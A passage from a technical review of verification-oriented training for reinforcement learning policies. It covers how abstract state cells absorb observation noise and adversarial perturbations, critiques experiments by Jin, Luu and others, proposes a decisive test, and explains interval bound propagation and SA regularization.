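| Components | Example | Stays in the cell under noise | Stays in the cell under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Mountain Car | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 4 | CartPole | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 12 | Quadrotor | 0.54 | 0.07 |

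When the input has twelve components, an attacker who can shift each one by up to a tenth of a cell's width can usually move the input into a different cell, but random noise of the same size leaves it in the same cell more than half the time.

Cell widths in published experiments vary so much that the same perturbation budget can be negligible on one grid and overwhelming on another. In Mountain Car, for example, the error might be up to 0.003 in both position and velocity. The cells in the running example, 0.2 wide in position and 0.02 in velocity, then absorb 92% of random errors and protect 68% of states from an attacker. The grid that Jin and colleagues (2021) call coarse has widths of 0.01 and 0.001. It absorbs 14% of random errors and protects no states, because the attacker can always change the velocity cell. Their finest grid, with widths of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, absorbs practically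 no errors, even random ones. If a policy trained on that grid withstands such errors, the network must be responsible.

### States that gather at the edges

The formulas assume that states are spread evenly within their cells, but a task can concentrate them at an edge. In Mountain Car, a suitable grid needs a cell boundary at velocity zero, and the car starts at rest, exactly on that boundary. Random noise puts it in the wrong velocity cell about half the time, and an attacker can do so with an arbitrarily small perturbation.

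Wider cells absorb more on average over evenly spread states, but they can absorb less at a particular state. In the example, with velocity cells 0.02 wide that start at −0.07, a resting car is in the middle of its cell, which absorbs errors of up to 0.01. If the developer replaces the seven cells with two cells of width 0.07 that meet at zero, the same car is on an edge and the grid absorbs nothing there. Wider cells are certain to help every state only if each new cell is a union of old ones, so that no new edges appear.

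Balancing tasks can have the same problem. A policy that pushes right on one side of a line and left on the other tends to drive the system back to the line, where the policy's action is easiest to change. An attacker who succeeds early may also steer the system towards edges. Developers should therefore measure absorption on recorded trajectories, as the share of visited states more than $\varepsilon$ from every edge, preferably both with and without an attack.

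### A certificate that leaves out the edges

Even a formal check can easily overlook the edges of cells. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction*, apply the method to images by replacing each pixel value with an interval. They describe the perturbation as "dissolved" by the abstraction. An attack can move a pixel value $x$ anywhere from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$. The method requires intervals at least $2\varepsilon$ wide, so that this range touches at most two of them, and assigns the whole range to the interval that covers more of it.

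That interval always contains the original pixel. The verifier runs the network once, on the intervals of the original image, and counts the image as robust if the label is right. In use, however, the classifier receives only the perturbed image. The perturbation can move a pixel near the edge of its interval into the neighbouring one, and the verifier never checks that input.

The published figures fit this reading. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest network has a "verified error" of 0.89% at a budget of 0.1 and an ordinary accuracy of 99.11%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same architecture has a verified error of 25.52% at 2/255 and an accuracy of 74.48%. The two numbers add up to 100%, within rounding, for every network and budget for which the paper lists both, so the verified error is the error on unperturbed images. The reported reductions of up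 to 95.64% are not evidence of greater robustness, because they compare this error with the worst-case errors of other methods.

A correct check would run the network on every combination of intervals that the perturbed image can reach. That is feasible for a control task with few components, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so there are usually far too many combinations.

### What happens when the observation leaves the cell

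A perturbation that crosses a cell edge, however small, changes the network's input by a whole cell width. With cells 0.2 wide, moving the observed position from 0.1999 to 0.2001 changes the two position inputs from 0 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.4. Each input changes by a thousand times the perturbation of 0.0002.

These jumps are rare but large. If the state is uniformly distributed, an error of size $|\delta|$ crosses an edge with probability $|\delta|/d$, and each crossing shifts the input by $d$. The average shift is therefore $|\delta|$, the same as without cells.

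Dividing the state space into cells can make policies with real-valued actions less robust. Suppose the ideal force rises by 10 for each unit of one state component, and an attacker can change that component by up to 0.01. The attacker can then change the force of a smooth policy with this slope by 0.1 in every state. With cells 0.1 wide and the same overall slope, the attacker can change the force by 1, but only in the 20% of states near an edge. The average change is 0.2, twice that of the smooth policy.

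Cells can still help, because ordinary networks are often much steeper over short distances than the task requires. If an ordinary policy had a local slope of 100, the attacker could change the policy's force by about 1 in every state, five times the average change with cells. The benefit therefore depends on how steep the ordinary policy would have been over short distances.

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, use nearly the same mechanism purely as a defence, without verification. They replace each component of the observation with the nearest of a few learned values. To explain the benefit, they prove that for a sufficiently smooth policy the loss of value under attack is at most

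$$\zeta\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert q(s)-q(\hat s)\rVert_2,$$

where $q$ is the rounding step and $\zeta$ is a constant. But the maximum covers all states, including those at an edge, where the difference is the whole distance between two neighbouring values. For small budgets, coarser rounding therefore makes the bound larger. The bound can't explain why coarse rounding would protect a policy. The rarity of crossings can, provided that the policy recovers from an occasional wrong action.

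Rounding inside a network can either shrink or enlarge a perturbation. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rounded the outputs of an image classifier's first layer to eight levels and measured the difference between clean and attacked images. Rounding reduced the difference for weak attacks but enlarged it once the attack could change pixels by more than 3 of 255 brightness levels. Later layers amplify small differences, so even a weak attack can grow large enough there for rounding to enlarge it further. Cells at the input avoid this amplification because they act before the first layer.

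### When the neighbour agrees

Leaving the cell does no harm if the neighbouring cell has the same action. For policies that choose from a short list of actions, this is common. Let $q$ now be the share of edges with different actions on the two sides. In one dimension, the share of states in which an attacker can change the action is then

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{d}\,q.$$

The Mountain Car policy that pushes in the direction of motion has one such edge, at velocity zero. With a budget of 0.003, about 4% of the velocity range is therefore vulnerable at any cell width, as long as a cell edge lies at zero. Halving the cell width doubles the number of edges, but the new edges all separate cells with the same action, so $q$ falls by about half.

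The amount of perturbation a cell can absorb is a lower limit on robustness. Because each cell has only one action, a perturbation within this limit cannot change the action, whatever the network has learned. Protection against larger perturbations depends on whether training has led the network to treat neighbouring cells alike.

### How refinement reduces absorption

Each time *Trainify* halves a failing cell, it doubles the share of states from which an attacker can leave the cell along that dimension. With a budget of 0.01, cells that start at a width of 0.2 change as follows along one dimension:

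| Splits | Cell width | Stays in the cell under noise | Stays in the cell under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.60 | 0 |

After four splits, the cells guarantee no protection against this attacker, although they still absorb most random errors. Proving more properties can therefore reduce robustness. Only the cells that the program splits lose robustness, but those are the cells in which it couldn't prove a property, and they often lie near a safety limit, where a wrong action is more likely to be dangerous.

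Splitting a cell reduces the perturbation it can absorb, but this makes the policy less robust only if it chooses different actions in the two halves. That is likely, both because a split is meant to let the policy act differently in each half and because the agent visits each half less often than it visited the whole cell, which leaves the network less experience from which to learn the right action in each.

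Image classifiers show how steep the trade-off can be. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rounded the colour values of CIFAR-10 images to a few levels and retrained a classifier on them. Their attack could change each colour value by up to 2 brightness levels, and it replaced the rounding step's zero gradient with the gradient of a smooth approximation. The second column applies the absorption formula to each colour value, assuming brightness is evenly spread.

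| Levels | Colour values that stay in their cell under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 80.4% | 46.4% |
| 8 | 89% | 92.3% | 28.1% |
| 16 | 76% | 94.2% | 13.8% |
| 32 | 51% | 94.8% | 6.1% |
| No rounding | 0% | 95.0% | 4.2% |

More levels improve accuracy on clean images but make the classifier easier to attack. Even with two levels, an attacker can push about 48 of the 3,072 values across a cell boundary, which may be why accuracy under attack remains below 50%. In a control task with a few components, an attacker has far fewer boundaries to exploit.

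A proof can also cover perturbations that the cells can't absorb. Jin and colleagues (2021) verified both Mountain Car properties while allowing the car's true position to shift by up to $10^{-4}$ at each step, ten times the width of their position cells. The graph tripled to 3.9 million cells, and the check took about an hour. However, these shifts affected the true state and not the observation.

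### Keeping cells wide

The conflict is partly avoidable because the verifier doesn't have to use the same cells as the policy. It could split a cell into smaller pieces to compute the next states more precisely, while the network still receives the original cell and chooses one action for all the pieces. If the property then holds, the earlier failure was a false alarm and the policy needs no change. The program would split the policy's own cell and retrain only if the property still failed. *Trainify* doesn't distinguish these cases, so some of its splits reduce absorption unnecessarily. BBReach, the tool by Tian and colleagues, already follows regions smaller than a cell without giving the network a finer input.

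Neighbouring cells that share an action can be merged, which is roughly the reverse of splitting. *ATA*, a method for explaining trained policies, groups cells so that each group has a single action. Merging cells in a finished policy doesn't make it more robust, because every state keeps its action. It only raises the computed absorption closer to the policy's actual robustness. If training continues, merging does affect the policy, because the network then receives the merged cell as one input and can't learn different actions for its parts. The merged region must be a box so that its lower and upper bounds still describe it. Larger cells can also make a proved property fail verification again, unless the verifier keeps the finer pieces.

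A training penalty can make neighbours agree where merging would be too rigid. For example, the program could add

$$\kappa\sum_{c'\in K_\varepsilon(c)}\lVert N(c)-N(c')\rVert^2$$

to the loss for each visited cell $c$, where $K_\varepsilon(c)$ is the set of cells in which a false observation could fall and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With few components and a small budget, the program can list these cells exactly, so it needs no gradient search for the worst one. For real-valued actions, this directly reduces the jumps at the edges. Luu and colleagues combine their rounding with an existing penalty of this kind, and Lin and colleagues limit the steepness of every layer. In the latter case, accuracy under attack with 5-bit rounding rose from 30.2% to 51.8%, slightly above the same network without rounding. Too strong a penalty would also blur decisions that have to be sharp,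 such as whether to brake at an amber light.

The remaining option is to put edges only where they are needed. If a component needs only one interval, as position does in Mountain Car, no error in that component changes the policy's input. If an edge is needed but its exact location is flexible, it should lie where the system rarely goes. MNIST is an easy case, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white and an edge halfway between them is far from both. By reducing pixels to two levels, Chen and colleagues raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75% without retraining it, for perturbations of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In control tasks, the values that Luu and colleagues learn adapt to the observations the agent encounters, so the edges can move away from frequent states. No placement helps a car that starts at rest, because the policy needs an edge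 at velocity zero.

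## What experiments show about abstract training and robustness

Jin and colleagues (2022) tested their expectation that cells make a policy robust by adding random noise to the states. For each of six tasks, they compared a policy trained on cells with one trained in the ordinary way. Both received

$$s'=(s_1+X_1,\dots,s_n+X_n),\qquad X_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where the noise $X_i$ has mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every component. They raised $\sigma$ from zero through 200 levels and ran each policy 20 times per level. One level added 0.0003 to $\sigma$ in Tora, 0.0005 in Mountain Car and B1, 0.00125 in Pendulum, 0.002 in B2 and 0.005 in CartPole.

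Without noise, the two policies for each task scored almost the same. Both lost return as the noise grew, but while the noise was small, the policy trained on cells lost return more slowly. Jin and colleagues attribute this to absorption, and they claim the advantage only for perturbations "in a reasonable range". They also say that wider cells gave more robust policies in further experiments, but they publish no data from these.

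### What the noise test can support

Real sensors produce random errors, and a developer worried only about those doesn't need to test against an attacker. The equal scores without noise also matter, because a policy that is mediocre from the start can look steady. The result held across the tasks. If the two methods were equally robust and chance decided each comparison, the method that uses cells would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six.

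That calculation assumes fair comparisons, but at least two of the ordinary policies were poor. The ones for CartPole and B2 violated their required properties even in simulations without noise. Each comparison also uses only one training run per method, so part of any gap could be due to chance variation between runs.

Jin and colleagues don't say where the reasonable range ends, so it is hard to name a result that would contradict them. Using one $\sigma$ for all components makes the range even harder to interpret. In Mountain Car, $\sigma=0.025$ is 1.4% of the range of positions but 18% of the range of velocities. A developer with real sensors would want the noise scaled to each sensor.

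The comparison also leaves out any method designed for robustness, so it can show that cells are better than no defence but not whether they are better than the alternatives, which a developer choosing a defence needs to know. Because the noise is random, the test gives little indication of how the policies would perform against an attacker.

### How much absorption could explain

Jin and colleagues don't report the cell widths of the policies in this test, so their explanation is difficult to check. Other work by the group gives widths for the same tasks. The table uses these to estimate how often a noisy observation falls in the same cell as the true state, assuming that states are spread evenly within cells. The Mountain Car widths come from the worked example in *Trainify*, and the B1, B2 and Tora widths come from experiments by Tian and colleagues.

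| Task | Assumed cell widths | Largest $\sigma$ | Level 10 | Level 50 | Level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.2, 0.02 | 0.1 | 78% | 27% | 5% |
| B1 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.1 | 64% | 9% | 1% |
| B2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 71% | 14% | 1% |
| Tora | 0.2 in all four | 0.06 | 95% | 78% | 33% |

With these widths, absorption could plausibly explain most of the Tora curve but only the first part of the other three. The actual widths could be very different. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, a later paper from the group, needed 100 constant-action cells for B2. If these divide each component's range of −2 to 2 into ten intervals, they are 0.4 wide, and the figure for level 50 rises from 14% to 64%. For CartPole, the cells could instead be narrower than assumed. On the grid that Jin and colleagues (2021) needed to match ordinary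 training, noise at the first level would move the observation out of its cell 98% of the time.

The largest noise level in the Mountain Car experiments is $\sigma = 0.1$, while the car's velocity always stays between −0.07 and 0.07. With this much noise, even a car at top speed appears to be moving the wrong way almost a quarter of the time. No grid fine enough to be useful for the task could absorb such noise, so if the policy that acts on grid cells still does better at this level, something else must explain the advantage.

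One possible explanation is how the program handles impossible observations. For a car at rest, nearly half the noisy velocities at that noise level are outside the legal range. An ordinary network has to respond to these values even though none of them occurred in training. A program that assigns them to the outermost cell would instead give the policy an input that did occur in training. Jin and colleagues don't explain how their program handles such values, but if it assigns them to the outermost cell, part of the benefit comes from clipping the observations, which works just as well with an ordinary network.

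The gap between the curves may also reflect the quality of the ordinary policy. If both policies had learned to push in the direction of motion, and the grid had an edge at velocity zero, they would choose the same action for every observation, however noisy, and cells would make no difference. A gap therefore means that at least one policy has learned something else. For example, the ordinary network may choose wrong actions in small regions that noisy observations often fall into. Cells could remove such regions during training, but this is a different benefit from absorbing perturbations when the policy is in use.

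### Later tests by the same group

*Boosting Verification* repeated the noise test for policies with a linear rule in each cell, out of concern that the action might jump where two rules meet. It trained ten policies per method and used 100 noise levels, with 95% confidence intervals. The noise affected only the observation used to choose the action. On all eight tasks, the return fell about as fast as it did for ordinary networks as the noise increased.

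This result may support Jin and colleagues' explanation. A linear rule responds to changes within its cell, so it doesn't absorb small perturbations, and the advantage seen in *Trainify* should disappear, as it did. But this test used ten training runs where the earlier one used a single run, so the original advantage may have been luck. Training and testing ten constant-action policies alongside the others would have settled this. Such policies were trained, but only to count how many cells they needed. Two of the tasks, B1 and the quadrotor, also provide no evidence about jumps at cell edges, because each needed only one cell.

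Zhi and colleagues trained some policies on cells and others on exact states, then simulated both under the same noise, which is close to the right comparison. But they wanted to show that their bounds fit the simulations, and they don't discuss which kind of policy kept more of its return.

The group's evidence on cell width is weaker. *Trainify* states that wider cells are more robust, but the group has published no numerical results to support this. Tian and colleagues trained policies at five widths for each task, which could have been used to test the claim, but they used them to measure verification time.

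### Rounded observations under attack

Luu and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a grid helps against an attacker. They tested their own rounding method, which rounds each component to one of 8 or 16 learned values, and a uniform grid, which is very close to training on cells of equal size.

They trained policies with SAC on five simulated robots and attacked them with random noise, the MAD attack and the critic attack, using ten gradient steps for the last two. They also tested a competing method, SAC-SA, which adds Zhang and colleagues' penalty for actions that change under perturbation. Their robustness score is the average return over increasing attack budgets, on a scale where 100 is the best return. The table shows this score averaged over the three attacks and five training runs.

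| Task | Ordinary | Uniform grid | Learned values | SAC-SA | SAC-SA with uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 55.7 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Hopper | 46.1 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Ant | 44.8 | 44.7 | 53.2 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Reacher | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 72.5 | 89.6 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 83.7 |

On the first four tasks, the uniform grid gained about 3 points on average and SAC-SA gained 15. Adding the grid to SAC-SA gained less than one more point. On Ant, whose observation has 111 components, the grid didn't help, and under random noise alone it scored slightly worse than ordinary training (68.0 against 71.5). This fits how the grid absorbs perturbations, because with so many components, some are nearly always close enough to a cell edge for a small perturbation to push them across.

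Inverted Pendulum is the exception. It is also the task most like those of Jin and colleagues, since its state has four components and it closely resembles CartPole. The grid gained 17 points on this task and beat SAC-SA. Under the critic attack it scored 88.5, compared with 69.3 for ordinary training and 62.5 for SAC-SA. Cells may therefore be a good defence for small control tasks even though they do little for larger ones. One task is limited evidence, but it supports the claim more directly than the noise test does.

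Luu and colleagues also varied the number of values each observation component could take on Walker2d and Reacher. Using fewer values generally made the policy more robust, but using very few reduced the natural return, and 32 values gave little protection. These results are published evidence that the width of the rounding intervals affects robustness, which *Trainify* does not provide. Across their experiments, the loss of return correlated strongly with how far the attack moved the rounded observation.

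Rounding to learned values added about 5% to training time per iteration on Walker2d, while SAC-SA added 48%. Rounding helped less when the policy learned from a fixed dataset instead of by interacting with the environment. With a fixed dataset, the score rose from 59.3 to 67.2 on Walker2d but only from 39.6 to 41.4 on Hopper. Luu and colleagues tried different numbers of values in these tests and reported the best score, so even these gains are somewhat optimistic.

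They also used PGD to attack policies on two Atari games. On Freeway, a budget of 3/255 reduced the ordinary policy's score from 33.9 to 0, but a policy with a uniform grid still scored 32.7. At 5/255 it scored 27.8, close to the 28.5 of RADIAL, which trains on worst-case bounds. On Pong, a budget of 10/255 reduced the grid policy's score to −21, the lowest possible. That drop shows that the gradient was of some use to the attack, at least at that budget, so the high scores on Freeway are unlikely to be due entirely to gradient masking.

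### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Rounding removes the gradient, so an attack on a rounded input needs a substitute for it. When training their learned rounding, Luu and colleagues treat the rounding step as if it passed its input through unchanged, and an attacker can do the same.

Even with this substitute, the MAD attack is weak against cells because its gradient is zero throughout the starting cell, not just at the true state as with an ordinary policy. The attack can't begin until random noise moves the observation into another cell. The critic attack doesn't have this problem, because the estimated value of an action usually has a nonzero gradient even at the true state.

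The scores are consistent with some stalling. Averaged over the five tasks, learned values raised scores by 16 points under MAD, 11 under the critic attack and 6 under random noise. A policy that really was more robust could produce the same pattern, so this is only a reason for suspicion. Luu and colleagues also used no learned attacker, which is a larger gap in the evidence. PA-AD ruined an ordinary Walker2d policy that MAD and the critic attack had hardly harmed, so scores under those two weaker attacks don't rule out a similar collapse here.

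A defence can do well in its inventors' tests and still be broken, as happened in image classification with thermometer encoding. This 2018 defence replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, with more ones for brighter pixels. It held up well against attacks its inventors designed for such discrete inputs, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke it by replacing the encoding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were unhelpful to attackers. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

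The parallel with control is incomplete. In a task with few components, coarse cells do stop many perturbations, and an attacker can try every cell within reach without approximating anything. A conclusive test is therefore much easier for Mountain Car than it was for images.

### A test that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use tasks small enough for an exhaustive search across cell edges. B2, Mountain Car, CartPole and Tora would be suitable because an attacker with a budget below half a cell width has at most 16 cells to try per step. Adding Walker2d would test whether any benefit persists with 17 components, though a proof about whole trajectories is probably infeasible for that task.

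Mountain Car shouldn't be the only test of whether abstract training improves robustness, because the car starts at rest and no cell width can protect its first push from perturbations. A failure there would be weak evidence about tasks in which the system starts well inside a cell.

For each task, the experimenter would train these policies, with about 20 runs of each:

- an ordinary policy, and the same policy with observations clipped to the legal range;
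- policies on fixed grids, each with half the cell width of the one before, plus one grid so fine that it absorbs nothing;
- policies from the full *Trainify* loop, saved before the first split and after the last;
- policies trained on worst-case bounds and policies trained against an attacker, each with and without a grid.

The very fine grid serves as a control, because its policy has the same doubled inputs and training program as the others but none of the absorption. With 20 runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods' averages is about a third of the standard deviation between runs, compared with 1.4 times the standard deviation when each method has one run, as in the original test.

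Attack budgets should be given for each state component, both in physical units and as a fraction of the cell width. The experimenter would report the final cell widths after splitting and how many visited states lie within the budget of a cell edge. Random noise would remain in the test as a control. The first attack would list every cell within the budget, run the network on each, and pick the cell whose action has the lowest estimated value in the true state. The second would be a learned attacker that chooses among the same cells but plans ahead. Policies without cells would be tested against SA-RL and PA-AD, with an equally wide search over settings. Each policy's result would be its lowest return under any attack.

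The graph that covers false observations would provide the certified return. In Mountain Car each step has a reward of −1, so if the graph has no loop before the flag, an attacker can force at most as many steps as its longest path contains. Suppose the longest path has 150 steps and the strongest attack found forces 140. The worst-case return is then between −150 and −140, so a stronger attack could lower the return by at most 10 and is unlikely to change the conclusion. For policies that act on exact states, reachable sets could provide a similar bound.

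Two further measurements would show whether any benefit comes from absorption. The simpler one is to run the ordinary policy under noise, but give it the true state whenever the noisy observation is in the same cell as the true state. This requires no new training and gives the policy only the benefit of absorption. If its return rises to that of the policy trained on cells, absorption is enough to explain the gap in the noise test.

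The other measurement is the tolerated budget, which could be defined as the largest budget at which a policy loses at most a tenth of its advantage over random actions. Halving the cell width should roughly halve the tolerated budget if absorption is responsible, but hardly change it if the network has learned to treat neighbouring cells alike.

| Comparison | Result that would support the claim | Result that would count against it |
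|---|---|---|
| Wide cells and ordinary training, at similar natural return | Higher attacked return on most tasks | A gain under noise that disappears under edge search |
| Wide cells and the very fine grid | Only wide cells help | Both help equally |
| Cells and robust training | Similar attacked return, or a clear gain from combining them | Much lower attacked return and no gain from combining them |
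| Before and after splitting | The verified policy keeps its attacked return | The splits that make the proof possible remove the robustness |

The last row is the most relevant to whether one method can provide both the proof and the robustness. A policy on wide cells might withstand attacks but fail verification, then pass verification after enough splits but no longer withstand attacks. A paper could then correctly report both results even though no single policy had both properties. The test therefore has to report the certificate and the return under attack for the same finished network.

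## Training on worst-case bounds

Abstract training makes a policy easier to verify by reducing the number of distinct inputs. Other methods keep the exact state as the input and change the weights instead. During training, a program computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs when the observation is off by up to $\varepsilon$, and the loss penalizes limits that are too wide or too low, so the policy becomes easier to verify as it learns its task. The best-known methods from 2020 and 2021 certify single decisions, while several later ones certify returns.

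### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute such limits is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with an interval and works forward layer by layer. For example, a unit might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The observation is $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.2$, and each component may be off by 0.1, so $x_1$ lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.1, 0.3]$. Because $x_2$ has a negative weight, the smallest sum combines the smallest $x_1$ with the largest $x_2$, which gives $0.8-0.3=0.5$. The largest sum is $1.2-0.1=1.1$. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the output lies in $[0.5, 1.1]$.

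For a whole layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the program tracks the centre $c$ and half-width $r$ of every interval:

$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass. Training can also follow the gradient of the bounds and adjust the weights to narrow them.

Intervals don't capture how two units depend on the same input. Suppose a second unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)$, has the interval $[0.9, 1.5]$, and the two units' outputs are a DQN policy's Q-values for "right" and "left", respectively. The value for "left" is higher by $2x_2$, which is between 0.2 and 0.6, so the policy always goes left. But the two intervals overlap between 0.9 and 1.1, so they aren't enough to prove this. The bounds they give on the difference are −0.2 and 1.0, a range three times as wide as the true one.

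Linear relaxations are tighter. They bound each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers, so common terms such as $2x_1$ can cancel. In this example they are exact, because neither unit's sum can change sign. If the sum $z$ can lie anywhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$, one common choice is

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

For a range from −1 to 3, these lines allow any output from 0 to 0.75 at $z=0$, where the true output is 0. Such errors grow with the budget and with the number of layers.

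Lipschitz policy networks don't need bound propagation, because a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant already bounds how much its output can change for a given change in input. The DQN variant by Nie and colleagues works this way. However, the same limit applies in every state. In Mountain Car, the policy must be steep near velocity zero but can be flat elsewhere, and a penalty on bounds around each visited state restricts such a policy less.

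### Why loose bounds flatten a policy

The easiest way for training to narrow a bound is to make the network react less to its input. Consider a policy whose force is $kx$, where $x$ is typically about 0.1 in size and the ideal slope $k$ is 10. Let the cost of a wrong slope be $0.01(k-10)^2$. A perturbation of up to $\varepsilon$ can move the force within a range $2\varepsilon k$ wide, but the verifier's bound is $m$ times as wide. Training then minimizes

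$$0.01\,(k-10)^2+2m\varepsilon k.$$

A loose bound has the same effect as a larger perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the minimum is at a slope of $k=10-m$, where $m$ is the ratio of the bound's width to the exact width. An exact verifier ($m=1$) reduces the slope to 9, a bound three times too wide reduces it to 7, and one ten times too wide reduces it to 0, which leaves a constant policy.

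Training on worst-case bounds removes some of their looseness, because the weights adapt to the verifier. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021) that image classifiers trained on bounds can reach much higher certified accuracy, even with a verifier that is loose on ordinary networks.

Bounds are usually loosest at the start, before this adaptation, so raising the budget too fast can ruin training. With $m=10$, the full budget immediately makes the policy in the example constant, while a tenth of the budget only lowers its slope to 9. Raising it too fast matters more in reinforcement learning than in image classification. A classifier that has become constant still receives the same training images, but a Mountain Car policy that always pushes right never reaches the flag, so it collects little data that could help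 it recover.

Training programs therefore raise the budget gradually. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) start the budget at $10^{-12}$ and increase it exponentially, then linearly. For Hopper, it reached its full value after 400,000 of 500,000 steps. For Ant, one variant of their method reached the full budget after 4 million steps instead of 800,000. That variant also used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slower schedule.

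### Keeping the action steady

Zhang and colleagues gave the first widely used method its theoretical basis in 2020. They show that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state. In their three-state example, always taking the first action is worth 0 in one state and 100 in the other two, while tossing a coin is worth 50 in all three. They therefore don't look for an optimal policy but limit how much an attack can cost any given one:

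$$\max_s\Bigl[V_\pi(s)-\min_\nu\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\Bigr]\le\alpha\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\bigr),\qquad \alpha=2\Bigl[1+\tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]\max|R|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the amount of probability that the false observation moves from some actions to others. It is 0 if the action probabilities stay the same and 1 if the policy switches to entirely different actions.

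The printed constant is slightly too small. Call the largest distance $D$. A false observation moves at most a share $D$ of the probability to worse actions, and two Q-values differ by at most $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$. Each step therefore loses at most the product of these two numbers, and the discounted sum over all steps is at most

$$\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D.$$

The printed constant would agree if the 1 in its brackets were $1/(1-\gamma)$. A small example confirms the error. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while it stays in a good state. A wrong action gives a reward of −1 and traps the agent in a state where every later reward is also −1. The policy never takes the wrong action on a true observation but takes it with probability 0.1 on a false one. With $\gamma=0.5$, the attack lowers the value from 2 to 1.27. This loss of 0.73 exceeds the printed bound of 0.6 but is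 within the corrected bound of 0.8.

At a discount factor of 0.99, the correction hardly matters, since the constant rises only from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward. Either way, the constant is about 100 times the largest possible loss, so this bound is very loose, like the version by Nie and colleagues. It is informative only if no perturbation moves more than about 1% of the action probability. The theorem is a reason to keep actions steady, but it doesn't usefully guarantee the return.

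The training method, SA regularization (for "state-adversarial"), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For DDPG, the penalty is proportional to the largest change in the action,

$$\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\rVert_2,$$

and for PPO it is the squared change in the mean action, scaled by the policy's own variance. For DQN, it compares the usual action $a^*$ with its closest rival:

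$$\sum_s\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\,-c\Bigr\}.$$

This penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ throughout the box.

The program can estimate the inner maximum in two ways. A gradient search finds a bad observation but may miss the worst one, so it can underestimate the maximum. A linear relaxation gives an upper bound, so reducing that bound also limits the true maximum. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN policies both ways with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Each cell below lists the natural return, the return under PGD and the share of actions the verifier could certify.

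| Game | Trained with a gradient search | Trained on bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0% | 21.0 / 21.0 / 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0% | 30.0 / 30.0 / 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 / 0% | 1,235 / 1,232 / 98% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 / 0% | 44,638 / 44,732 / 48% |

The Pong policy trained with a search won every point under attack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of its actions. A policy can therefore be robust without being verifiable. On these games, only training on bounds produced both properties, though it reduced the natural return on Freeway by about a tenth.

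Bounds were less successful for simulated robots. Under the strongest of five attacks, PPO policies trained on bounds earned 1,224 on Hopper, 2,076 on Walker2d and 4,690 on Humanoid. Policies trained with a search earned 1,403, 2,468 and 6,074, and ordinary policies earned less than 1,000 on each. Looser bounds may have reduced performance here, although the comparison uses one policy per method. With DDPG on Inverted Pendulum, however, the policy trained on bounds kept its full return of 1,000, while the one trained with a search kept 423.

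These penalties also don't limit the cumulative effect of small changes in the action over an episode, and one of the Ant policies that PA-AD ruined had been trained with such a penalty.

### Ignoring harmless changes

SA regularization penalizes a change of action even when both actions are equally good. RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, penalizes a possible change in proportion to how much it would matter. Its loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For DQN the adversarial loss at a state $s$ with recorded action $a$ is

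$$\sum_y d_y\,\max\Bigl(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 d_y\Bigr),\qquad d_y=\max\bigl(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\bigr),$$

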